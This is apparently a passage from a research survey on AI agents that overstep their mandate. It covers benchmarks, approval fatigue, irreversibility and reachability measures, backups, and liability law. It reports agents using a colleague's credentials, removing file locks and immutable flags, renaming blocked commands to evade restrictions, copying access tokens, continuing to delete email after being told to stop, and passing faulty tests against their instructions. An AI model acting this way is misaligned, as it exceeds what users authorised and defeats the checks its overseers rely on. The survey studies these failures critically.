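Qu and colleagues measure agents against the scope that the prompt authorises. They turn that scope into a fixed list of forbidden actions for each scenario before any agent runs. The fixed list makes the scoring consistent, but it restricts the benchmark to tasks whose limits someone can write down in advance.

In a separate experiment, Qu and colleagues tested what happens when the prompt no longer states those limits. They wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that one included a passage setting out what the user consented to. They ran both versions in Claude Code with three different language models:

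| Model | Overstepped with the scope stated | Overstepped without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Qu and colleagues conclude that an agent given a stated scope matches its actions to that text instead of working out the boundaries of the task. A simpler explanation is that agents, like people, make fewer mistakes when told the rules. Either way, these agents were much better at following a literal limit than at inferring an unstated one, and most users do not state their limits. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the gap for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6 in the full benchmark, which also varied the wording and the files.

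*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) classifies an agent as overeager when it materially exceeds its "effective mandate", even if the result is good. The effective mandate is what a reasonable user would understand themselves to have authorised, given the request, any stated limits, any permissive phrases such as "do whatever it takes", and approvals given earlier in the session. A judge model assesses whether the action was necessary, whether it would surprise a reasonable user, and whether it crossed an explicit limit.

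Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway through, and had another model continue it by playing both the user and the computer. They wanted to keep the setting realistic because models may behave differently when they suspect a test. They continued each session in three ways, one for each situation they wanted to test, with each of three models (Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro), for 900 audits in total.

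Overall scores were low, averaging between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10. The rates for particular behaviours varied far more:

- When GitHub rejected the agent's login and a colleague's valid credentials were stored nearby, the agents used them in 1% to 6% of audits. In some audits the agent never came across the credentials, so the true tendency may be higher.
- When the user only asked questions, such as why a program was slow, the agents changed files anyway in 6% to 31% of audits. Kimi K3 did so about twice as often as the next model.
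- When a file needed for the task was read-only, the agents tried to get around the lock in 87% to 94% of audits.

The last figure may overstate the problem, because a read-only error can be a fault as well as a prohibition. Lim and Neo therefore repeated those audits with a written project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing the protection. Kimi K3 still bypassed it in 13 of 100 audits, and in one of them it acknowledged the rule and then looked for a way around it. Unclear authority thus explains most of the original behaviour, but not those 13 cases.

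The locked file also shows a weakness in the permissions baseline. The agent had no permission to edit the file, but it could often remove the lock. If permission means whatever the system lets the agent do, then unlocking the file was permitted. In one audit, GPT-5.6 Terra found that a special flag made the file unchangeable, cleared the flag, edited the file and never restored the protection.

Even a rule as simple as "do not change files when the user only asks a question" can be interpreted in different ways. A person checked ten of those audits and disagreed with the judge model on three. In each, the agent had edited only comments, notes or similar text, which the person considered too minor to count. Lim and Neo kept the stricter rule that any change to a file counts. Their judge also belongs to the same model family as DeepSeek V4 Pro, so small differences between that model's results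 and the others' are not reliable.

Developers' own reports use less consistent baselines. Lim and Neo quote three from 2026:

- OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol going beyond the user's authorisation to keep a task running. In one case it copied access tokens to a remote computer to restart a stalled job, when the user had asked only to keep the job alive.
- Anthropic reported rare attempts by Claude Mythos 5 to get around restrictions in pursuit of the user's goal, such as giving a blocked command a different name.
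- Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K3, described "excessive proactiveness", in which the model makes unexpected decisions when it meets a minor problem or an ambiguous request.

OpenAI defines overstepping by authority, Anthropic by permissions, and Moonshot by what the user expected. Because these definitions differ, readers cannot use them to tell which model oversteps least. OpenAI and Anthropic also found their cases by monitoring large amounts of internal use, which outside researchers cannot repeat.

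*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) tests gradual escalation with 157 sequences of office requests. A simulated employee begins with harmless edits and in most sequences later makes a risky request, such as removing the need for human approval from a software-release policy. The benchmark uses a different baseline, under which an agent fails if the file ends up in an unsafe state that the researchers defined beforehand. Across nine models, agents failed in 44.4% of the scored cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest failure rate, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the highest, at 92.9%.

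One group of sequences tests "scope expansion", where an agent's goals or actions extend beyond their original scope. Failure rates also varied widely here. Devstral 2512 failed in 25% of cases, its lowest rate for any of the benchmark's mechanisms, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite failed in at least 88%. But the simulated employee asks for the risky step, so an agent that complies is still following its literal instructions. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that agents obey too readily than that they take actions nobody requested.

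An employee cannot give an agent authority that the employee does not have. For example, someone who is allowed to edit a release policy may not be allowed to remove its safeguards. Failure rates were higher when the risky request came between the third and tenth messages than when it came first, possibly because earlier harmless work made the request seem routine. But the sequences also differed in content, so the order of the messages may not explain the whole difference.

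### When an agent asks too often

An agent that asked the consultant about every message would never overstep, but it would save her little or no work in tidying her inbox. Kolt notes the same problem with human agents, since each request for clarification takes up the principal's time and reduces the benefit of delegating. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

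Most tests of overstepping do not measure the burden of excessive questions and refusals. Lim and Neo explicitly exclude both from their scoring. Qu and colleagues record task completion separately, with encouraging results. OpenHands, the product that asks before continuing, completed 74.8% of its tasks, compared with 69.9% to 73.5% for the other three. But the figures exclude runs that timed out, and task completion does not measure how much of a person's attention the questions would take.

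Bisconti and colleagues come closer to measuring both errors. Their Safe Agency Score is

*S* = *B* × max(*C* − *U*, 0),

where *B* is the share of harmless tasks the agent completes correctly, *C* is the share of harmless tasks in which it actually changes the file, and *U* is the share of risky requests that lead to an unsafe file. An agent that never acts scores zero, and so does one that carries out risky requests as readily as harmless ones.

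When the researchers moved GPT-5.3 Codex from their own simple software to OpenAI's Codex, its failure rate on risky requests fell from 23.1% to 3.8%. Its Safe Agency Score also fell, from 68.5% to 0.6%, because it rarely made the harmless changes either, so the lower failure rate alone is not good evidence that the agent became safer. The score still does not distinguish asking a useful question from doing nothing, because the employee's messages are fixed in advance and a sensible question may go unanswered.

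Asking for approval too often can also make overstepping more likely, because tired users approve actions they should have stopped. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) therefore recommends focusing human attention on consequential actions that are hard to reverse, cases of high uncertainty, and actions that affect people other than the user. The paper found little public information about whether developers do this. Of 63 research papers, technical documents and other public sources on agents, 40 clearly described how the agent uses tools, but only six clearly described where a person or a policy could stop it. Some developers may have unpublished controls.

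Following this advice, the consultant's agent would archive newsletters without asking, request one approval for all the mailing lists, ask before deleting correspondence, and leave its reply to the client as a draft. The consultant would face about three decisions instead of several hundred. She would probably make them more carefully, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts grew. But those testers missed most of the commands even early in a session, so the agent should still move the threads to a recoverable folder after she agrees to delete them.

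## Whether irreversibility is a kind of harm or a measure of severity

If the consultant's agent guesses wrong and moves her threads to a recoverable folder, she loses a few minutes searching for them. She may lose the only record of an agreed fee if it deletes them permanently. The agent has gone equally far beyond its task in both cases, so a framework has to account for the difference in some other way. It could make irreversible harm a category or count irreversibility towards severity, but most frameworks have used irreversibility to decide which actions need a safeguard.

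### Where the frameworks put irreversibility

In discussing human approval, Shavit and colleagues suggest that a large irreversible payment may be too important to leave to an agent if there is even a small chance of error. Users can review other actions only afterwards, in a ledger, but those actions should be easier to reverse. Reversibility therefore affects when a person reviews an action, but it plays no part in the paper's definitions of failures, vulnerabilities and abuses.

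Microsoft's 2026 revision likewise lists reversibility under mitigations rather than as a failure mode. It recommends stricter approval for actions that are harder to undo and for those with a larger "blast radius", meaning the extent of the damage. An action can rate high on one of these measures and low on the other. An agent that takes a website offline for an hour affects many people, but engineers can restore the site. Deleting a family's only copy of a photograph is permanent, even though it affects few people.

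Singapore's IMDA comes closer to treating irreversibility as a measure of severity. None of its five harmful outcomes depends on irreversibility, but IMDA includes it among the factors that raise a risk's impact. For example, an agent can rebook a meeting it scheduled wrongly but cannot take back an email to an outside party. IMDA adds that a change may be hard to reverse because it creates an obligation, such as a contract or a sale. In its advice on human approval, however, IMDA lists irreversible actions as a trigger separate from high-stakes ones. A permanent deletion would therefore still go to a person for approval even if its overall risk score were low.

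One of IMDA's case studies shows how loosely a product can apply this principle. CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, needs no approval to read files. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, but approval to run a shell command can be permanent for a project or for that command. Shell commands can delete whole folders, so the longest-lasting approval covers some of the least reversible actions. CodeBuddy asks for approval again if a command looks suspicious, even when the user has approved similar ones.

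Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, treats reversibility as more independent of severity in its 2025 paper *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*. The paper recommends automated monitoring that can halt an agent or alert a person. It bases how robust the monitoring should be on three separate factors: the stakes of the agent's actions, their reversibility, and what the agent's design enables it to do. It classifies payments, messages, and deleting or overwriting data as irreversible. This list is easy to apply but crude, since a deletion is reversible if someone has a backup.

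Other frameworks also lack a category of harm defined by irreversibility. GovTech's register has an entry for unrequested deletion and lists recoverability as the first control, while OWASP reserves approval for high-impact actions. The closest is "loss of control" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. That category concerns control over AI systems, so it would not include a lost file.

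### The case for a category and the case against

A separate category would make permanent losses easier to count. Anthropic could estimate that 0.8% of its sampled tool calls appeared irreversible because it assessed irreversibility separately from risk. Its later study of auto mode combined the two on one scale from 0 to 10. A fully reversible action in the user's own workspace scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scored 10. A reader cannot tell from a score of 7 alone whether the deleted rows were recovered.

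Reversibility is also often easier to check than value. An agent tidying a folder may not know what an old backup is worth to the user, but software can look for another copy. Similarly, Claude Code's automated check looks at the current state of the project before a command that could discard a programmer's unsaved changes, because the command is harmless if there are no changes to discard.

Irreversibility is not harmful in itself. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette. People also want agents to pay bills, send messages and erase personal data when a customer asks. A harm category that included every irreversible action would consist mostly of tasks done properly.

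The label would also depend on facts unrelated to the agent's behaviour. When Claude deleted William Baude's syllabus, the loss was reversible only because Dropbox still had copies. If he had kept the file somewhere without copies, the same mistake would have belonged in a different category. Serious harm can also be reversible, as when Amazon's agent Kiro took a cloud service offline for about 13 hours.

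These are good reasons not to make irreversibility a kind of harm, but they don't justify combining it with severity in a single score. An incident record can state what the agent did, how much damage followed, and whether anyone could undo the damage. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) takes this approach to approval, with a gate that rates each action's reversibility and impact separately. The gate blocks some actions, lets low-risk ones through, and sends the rest to a person. Overly coarse classes cause it to block safe actions, and overly fine ones make its rules burdensome to maintain.

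### Measuring what an action puts out of reach

Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind wanted to discourage side effects of agents' actions without listing each one. Their measure, relative reachability, compares the situations still possible after an action with those that would have been possible without it.

Let *R*(*x*; *y*) be the highest probability, over everything the agent could do, of eventually getting from state *x* to state *y*. Let *s* be the current state, *s*′ the baseline state used for comparison, and *S* the set of all states. The relative reachability penalty is

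*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) Σ<sub>*x* ∈ *S*</sub> max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0).

For each state, the formula takes the reachability lost compared with the baseline, counts any gain as zero, and then averages the results.

Suppose a system has only three states: the records and their backup are intact, the records are gone but the backup remains, or both are gone. The first state is the baseline, and the agent can restore the records from the backup.

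| Current state | Can reach "both intact" | Can reach "records deleted" | Can reach "both deleted" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Records deleted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both deleted | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |

Deleting only the records scores 0 because every state can still be reached. Deleting both makes two of the three states permanently unreachable, so the score is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 2/3.

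A simpler measure than relative reachability depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline. It gives every irreversible action the maximum penalty, so breaking one vase counts the same as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures in a small simulated world where an agent had to move a box out of its way. The agent could push the box into a corner, where it would be stuck for good, or take a slightly longer route and push it somewhere it could be moved back from. The agent chose the corner under the simpler measure but almost always took the longer route under relative reachability. This result is a reason to treat irreversibility as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no category.

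If the baseline is the agent's starting state, the penalty also covers changes that other people make, which gives the agent a reason to prevent them. In another simulated world, an agent with this baseline took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore prefer to compare the current state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its last action.

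Methods that penalize side effects subtract the penalty, multiplied by a chosen weight, from the agent's reward for the task. An agent can then break eggs for an omelette, because the reward outweighs the penalty, but has no reason to break a vase to save a few steps. The formula does not distinguish requested losses from unrequested ones. That information has to come from the reward, which may be as incomplete as an instruction to tidy a folder.

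The measure also misses some kinds of harm. In the example above, deleting the records scores 0 even if restoring them takes a week. Krakovna and colleagues partly correct this in a version that multiplies reachability by a factor such as 0.99 for each step needed. If restoring the records took 100 steps, deleting them would score about 0.21. This version still leaves out burdens other than time, such as a specialist's fee for recovering the data.

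If the agent emailed the records to a stranger, the penalty would be 0, because the three states describe only the files. An engineer could add states for what the stranger knows, but then any message that gave someone new information would count as irreversible, even if it were harmless. The formula also gives every state equal weight, although most people would care far more about recovering their records than about being able to delete them again. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding weights, possibly learned from human feedback. They also acknowledge that nobody can compute the exact measure for anything more complex than a toy world, so for present agents the measure is more useful as a definition than as a tool.

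### How rare errors add up

Errors accumulate over a long task, so the value of approval depends on how many of them a person catches. Suppose each action has a 0.1% chance of being a harmful error, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one error in *n* actions is

1 − (1 − 0.001)<sup>*n*</sup>,

which is about 63% for 1,000 actions. If a person reviews every action and catches nine errors in ten, the error rate falls to 0.01% per action and the chance of at least one in 1,000 falls to about 9.5%.

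Real errors are unlikely to be independent. An agent that misreads an instruction may make dozens of wrong deletions in one run and none in the next, so fewer runs would contain errors than the formula predicts, but those runs would contain more of them. The assumption that people catch nine in ten errors is a bigger problem. It resembles OpenAI's estimate for Operator, but people caught a much smaller share in two experiments. The table applies the catch rates from those experiments to the same 1,000 actions.

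| Who or what reviews the actions | Share of bad actions stopped | Chance of at least one error in 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 63% |
| A person, as assumed above | 90% | 9.5% |
| Anthropic's automated check | 89% | 10% |
| Participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* who approved every action | About 60% | 33% |
| Anthropic's paid testers | 13.6% | 58% |
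| The same testers after 50 or more prompts | About 5% | 61% |

### Why people approve harmful actions

The participants had no background in software. They reviewed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, and stopped about 60% of the overreaching ones. Of the 34 people who had to approve every action, 12 let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet. Fatigue probably explains little of this, since the study took about 11 minutes on average.

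Some of those 12 may have been happy to lose an old timesheet. If so, they gave real consent, and the study's figures overstate how often approval failed. Participants also reported a strong sense of control under all three permission systems tested, including the one that allowed the most overreach, so users' satisfaction with an approval system is weak evidence that it protects them.

These participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, possibly because they read a plain description of each action while the testers had to interpret a command, though the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. The wording of prompts was a problem before agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites earlier research in which few people paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. It adds a problem specific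 to agents, whose actions may not contain the information needed to judge them. For example, a request to delete an old backup does not show what the backup contains.

Real incidents show both problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, including a few of those 80, the approval prompt did not explain what the command would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The reports cover only failures, so they cannot show how often approval prevented damage.

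In ordinary use of Claude Code, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. When prompts appear, users reject 3% of them, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. The gap suggests that users read plans more carefully than commands, though they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because they see a danger. Even a careful reader could approve a harmful plan, since a plan to "clean up old files" may not name the file that matters.

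Microsoft's red teams also found that they could often defeat human approval.

Adding a person to an automated check may not help much either. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers stopped only six dangerous commands that the check had allowed. The testers and the check together would have caught 89.6% of dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

### Asking less often

An agent can run with fewer approval prompts in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its mistakes cannot affect anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. The protection depends on setting up the sandbox correctly, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance because someone has to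 configure each new capability.

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would reduce the number of approval requests much further. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, a run of 1,000 actions includes about eight of them, few enough for a person to consider properly. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance that at least one of the eight is wrong is about 0.8%. That is a small risk for one user, but a company with 1,000 such runs a day should expect an irreversible error in about eight of them. The 0.8% figure is uncertain because Claude classified the actions and could not see everything that happened afterwards. It is also an average across different jobs, and an agent that answers customers' emails would take irreversible actions routinely.

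Salerno and colleagues suggest that the remaining prompts should also show whether the user could recover from the action. A prompt such as "Delete this folder, which has no other copy" would be more useful than the command alone. IMDA recommends requiring a written justification for high-risk decisions and blocking an action when no reviewer is available. It also advises organisations to track how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers approve everything or that the agent is reliable, so an organisation would need to check some approved actions before drawing a conclusion.

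### Stopping an agent partway

Experienced users rely less on approval and more on interruption. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for experienced users. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) includes real-time monitoring and steering, and auditing agents' work afterwards, among the key practices for overseeing agents.

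Interrupting an agent limits harm only if the agent stops. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* opens with a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. Both instructions were text for the model to interpret. If the software had required her approval before every deletion, or let her cut off the agent's access to the account, her control would not have depended on the model following them.

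Shavit and colleagues recommend that the off switch also let users stop one type of action, for example by withdrawing the agent's payment details. They recommend that a full shutdown also stop any other agents the agent has started. They warn that stopping an agent can sometimes do more harm than letting it continue, such as when it malfunctions while helping in a life-threatening emergency.

Shavit and colleagues recommend preparing a fallback in case a task is left half finished, but they leave open whether users who approve an action without one should share responsibility for the result. The order of the steps can also help. An agent moving records to a new system should copy them, check the copies, and delete the originals last, so that an interruption before the deletion leaves an untidy system but no lost records.

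### Undo and backup

Undo and backup help only if the copy still exists when someone notices the mistake. Kaffes writes in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong* that noticing can take hours or days. A recycle bin that empties every night would not help a professor who opens his lecture notes once a term. The copy also has to be somewhere the agent cannot delete it, because an agent with access to both the records and the backup can cause the loss that scored 2/3 in the earlier example.

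Few developers say publicly how users can recover from an agent's mistakes. Shi and DiFranzo found that only two of their 63 sources clearly explained recovery, while 37 clearly described how the system records an agent's actions. Some products may have recovery features that those sources did not mention. But a user who can find the command that destroyed a file in a log may still be unable to restore the file without a backup.

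Backups take up storage, and they conflict with requests to erase personal data for good. Users who make such requests want the deletion to be irreversible, so a short delay before the final deletion is a better safeguard than a permanent copy.

A delay can also help with messages and payments, which a backup can't undo. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a developer can restore a code repository, while a message the agent sent remains public. Holding an email for ten minutes gives the user time to cancel it, as does booking a refundable fare for a plane ticket. Both depend on the user noticing in time, and holding doesn't suit urgent messages.

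## Who is responsible when many parties could have prevented the harm

When nobody can undo a loss, someone has to bear it. If an agent sent to buy baking supplies books a non-refundable flight, the user pays for the ticket unless the developer, the deployer or the airline agrees to cover it or a court orders one of them to. Chan and colleagues treat responsibility for such a loss mainly as a moral question, Shavit and colleagues as a question of incentives, and Microsoft as a question of record-keeping.

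### Three answers to the plane ticket

Chan and colleagues leave responsibility with people, however agentic the system is. They compare companies and developers to employers, who can be liable for negligent hiring if they fail to take reasonable care in choosing or checking an employee who then causes harm. In the ticket example, the test is whether someone should have known that the agent was unfit to make purchases.

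The analogy does not settle who the employer is. The user chose the agent and gave it the task, but the user also lost the money, and the victim of negligent hiring is normally someone other than the employer. The deployer fits better, as a staffing agency that sent out a worker it had not checked. The developer is further removed, like the college that trained the worker. Chan and colleagues also call for attention to structural causes such as economic incentives and company culture. These might explain why a deployer released an agent too early, but identifying them would not return the user's money.

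Shavit and colleagues would instead ask which party departed from agreed best practices. If those practices include asking the user to confirm every payment, a deployer that left out the confirmation is at fault, and a user who confirmed the flight without reading the prompt is at least partly to blame.

This test identifies nobody if everyone followed the agreed practices and the agent bought the ticket anyway. Shavit and colleagues nevertheless want someone to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. Making one party pay regardless of fault would close the gap, but they do not choose such a rule and say they have no strong recommendations yet on how to structure accountability. They mention more radical proposals, including legal personhood for agents combined with compulsory insurance. Insurance could refund the ticket without anyone having to prove fault, but it would do less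 to prevent another unwanted purchase unless premiums rose for careless deployers.

They also expect responsibility to vary with the setting. The doctor may bear more of it when a hospital uses a diagnostic agent, while the company may bear more when it markets the same agent to consumers for personal diagnosis. By that reasoning, the deployer of a shopping assistant for the general public should bear more responsibility than the deployer of a tool for professional buyers, who can be expected to check an order.

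Microsoft's 2025 white paper *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues) lists "insufficient transparency and accountability" as a safety failure that already existed in other AI systems. It occurs when an agent makes a decision that should be traceable, but the software has not logged enough to trace it. In the paper's scenario, an organisation uses an agent to help decide annual rewards, and employees who are unhappy with theirs sue for discrimination. The organisation has to account for the decisions in court but has no record of how the agent reached them.

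A good log would also help with the ticket, since it could show what the agent read before it ordered the flight, which component placed the order, and whether the user saw a confirmation prompt. But if the log is complete, this failure has not occurred, even though the user has lost the money. Deciding who should pay requires another standard.

### Why blame is hard to place

These answers draw on an older debate about computers and responsibility. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whose 1996 work Chan and colleagues cite, described the "problem of many hands" in computing. Many people contribute to a piece of software, so when it causes harm, there may be no single person whose decision explains it. The ticket example raises this problem even if each company involved is small, because one team trained the model, another connected it to a payment card, and the user typed the request.

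Cobbe, Veale and Singh extended the idea in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023). Many AI products now depend on several companies that supply one another with models, data and services while the product is running. Each company often knows little about the others beyond those it deals with directly. A deployer may not know how the developer trained the model, and the developer may not know that the deployer gave the model a payment card, so it is hard for either of them to prevent a harm that arises from the combination.

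The "responsibility gap", a concept Chan and colleagues take from Goetze (2022), concerns engineers' distance from, and control over, the outcomes of the systems they design. Goetze concludes that human designers must still be accountable, however autonomous the system. This assigns moral responsibility but is hard on an engineer who worked on one small part of a model and could not have predicted that it would order a flight.

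In an automated system, the nearest person may also take the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Shavit and colleagues cite Elish, as well as Cobbe, Veale and Singh, in warning that a party may be held responsible for an outcome it could not reasonably have prevented.

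Human approval can easily put the user in this position, because a recorded click on "approve" looks like a decision. But Anthropic's experiment showed that people catch few dangerous commands late in a long session, so an approval given then is weak evidence that the user understood the action. A deployer that knows this and still relies on such approvals does more to shift blame to the user than to reduce the risk.

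Responsibility can also be spread across many people inside one company. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the European Commission's department for digital policy, analyses a commitment for providers of general-purpose AI models. Each provider has to allocate responsibility for overseeing systemic risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. It also has to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. The allocation makes it harder for one department to blame another. It does not divide responsibility between the provider and the companies or users further down the chain, and it does not cover harms too small to be systemic risks, such as an unwanted plane ticket.

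### Whether talk of agents excuses people

Some critics object that calling software an agent gives people an excuse. Chan and colleagues report the argument that such language hides human decisions and labour, and encourages the belief that AI systems became what they are without human intervention. Nissenbaum had already listed blaming the computer among the obstacles to accountability.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI and liability, describes how Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger in 2022 that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The ruling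 is only an indirect guide to unwanted purchases or deletions, because the chatbot gave wrong information and took no action of its own.

Chan and colleagues agree that hiding human responsibility is a danger, but they draw the opposite conclusion about the word. They argue that people who rule out in advance that software can have agency will find it harder to notice when they are handing over control, and that recognising a system's agency is compatible with holding its makers and users responsible. They cite a survey about fictional AI robots in which respondents generally did not regard the robots as moral agents and tended to hold the developers responsible.

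The reply is logically convincing, because human employees have far more agency than any software and courts still hold their employers liable. The survey is weaker support, because members of the public judging a fictional robot have no money at stake, unlike a company defending a lawsuit. The risk from the word "agent" therefore depends largely on whether courts and lawmakers accept the excuse.

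### What the law now settles

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, created by AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with that argument, so the law is preventive.

The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, fearing that courts might read it as barring all evidence about the AI, including evidence that another party was more at fault. The enacted law addresses this concern by allowing defendants to present evidence on causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the comparative fault of others.

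If the user with the unwanted ticket sued in California, the deployer could not use the agent's autonomy as a defense. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the purchase, that the user approved it, or that the model developer was mostly to blame. The user would still have to prove every element of the claim. The law thus keeps responsibility with people, in line with the position of Chan and colleagues, but leaves the court to decide which people are responsible.

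The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for some kinds of harm caused by defective products, without proof of fault, and it now counts software as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so it will not cover harm from agents already on sale by then.

Several of its rules deal directly with many hands:

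- A company that sells an agent under its own name counts as the manufacturer, even if another company built it.
- The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the product defective. A model inside an agent could be such a component.
- If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. The company that pays can then try to recover a share from the others.
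- A manufacturer's liability does not fall because a third party also contributed to the damage, although it may fall if the victim was at fault.
- A manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the victim.

Under these rules, a victim can claim compensation without first working out whether the developer or the deployer made the decisive mistake. The companies can argue about that afterwards, and they are better placed to do so because they hold most of the evidence. The rule on the victim's own fault is most likely to recreate a moral crumple zone, because a company could blame the user for clicking an approval prompt.

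It covers a much narrower range of damage. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) gives files deleted from a hard drive as an example of a loss that deserves compensation. Under it, purely economic loss should not trigger liability by itself. The table applies these limits to losses an agent might cause, assuming a court finds the agent defective.

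| Loss | Does the directive cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The only copy of a family's photographs | Yes | The data are private |
| Private files that the user restores from a free backup | Probably no payment for the files | The user has suffered no material loss |
| A professor's lecture notes | No | The data have a professional use |
| A company's live database | No | Only natural persons can claim, and the data are professional |
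| A non-refundable plane ticket | Apparently not | The loss is purely economic |

Even for the photographs, the owner has to show that the agent was defective, meaning it did not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. What that standard requires of an agent remains uncertain. A court will consider the product's instructions and its foreseeable use, so a deployer may argue that it warned users to keep backups. A manufacturer can also escape liability if scientific knowledge at the relevant time could not have revealed the defect. A company would struggle to use that defence if it had already published test results showing its model going beyond users' requests.

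Under the directive, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence if the victim's claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if the defendant fails to do so. The duty covers only evidence that the defendant has, so a deployer that never logged its agent's actions may have nothing to disclose, the same gap that Bryan and colleagues describe. The victim could then rely on another rule, under which a court presumes a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. Manufacturers can try to rebut either presumption.

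The owner of the plane ticket has to claim under national contract law or other national liability rules, which the directive leaves intact and which differ between countries. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps left when the EU withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, and the difficulty of assigning responsibility across the companies that contribute to an AI product. In October 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of the European Parliament were divided over reviving such rules.

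JPMorgan Chase is blocking outside agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). On 13 October, the bank also warned that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any losses, according to *Agents IA* (2026) in the French trade publication ActuIA. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) cites an Axios report, which Reuters could not immediately verify, that some agents appeared to have exceeded customers' instructions.

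JPMorgan, like the airline in the plane-ticket case, is a third party that can refuse to deal with an agent. The bank prevents harm when it blocks an agent, but in its warning it only says in advance that the customer should pay for any harm. That position has some merit, because the customer chose to share the login and the bank may have no way of knowing what the customer asked for. But if the customer pays, the agent's deployer would have little reason to build in a spending limit unless the customer has a claim against it. The bank's warning also does not determine what a court would decide.

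### When one agent copies another

The plane ticket case involves a single agent, so an investigator at least knows which software placed the order. Knowing this helps much less when agents influence one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on such influence, using six frontier models and 20,111 agents, with each working session counted as one agent.

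Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed that test. The agents' instructions were not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one input. Nobody had asked for this and the instructions prohibited it, so it counts as an unrequested action, although the only damage was a bad piece of code.

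When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of one another's work, with each submission automatically labelled as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced most of the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Among single agents that read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not see it.

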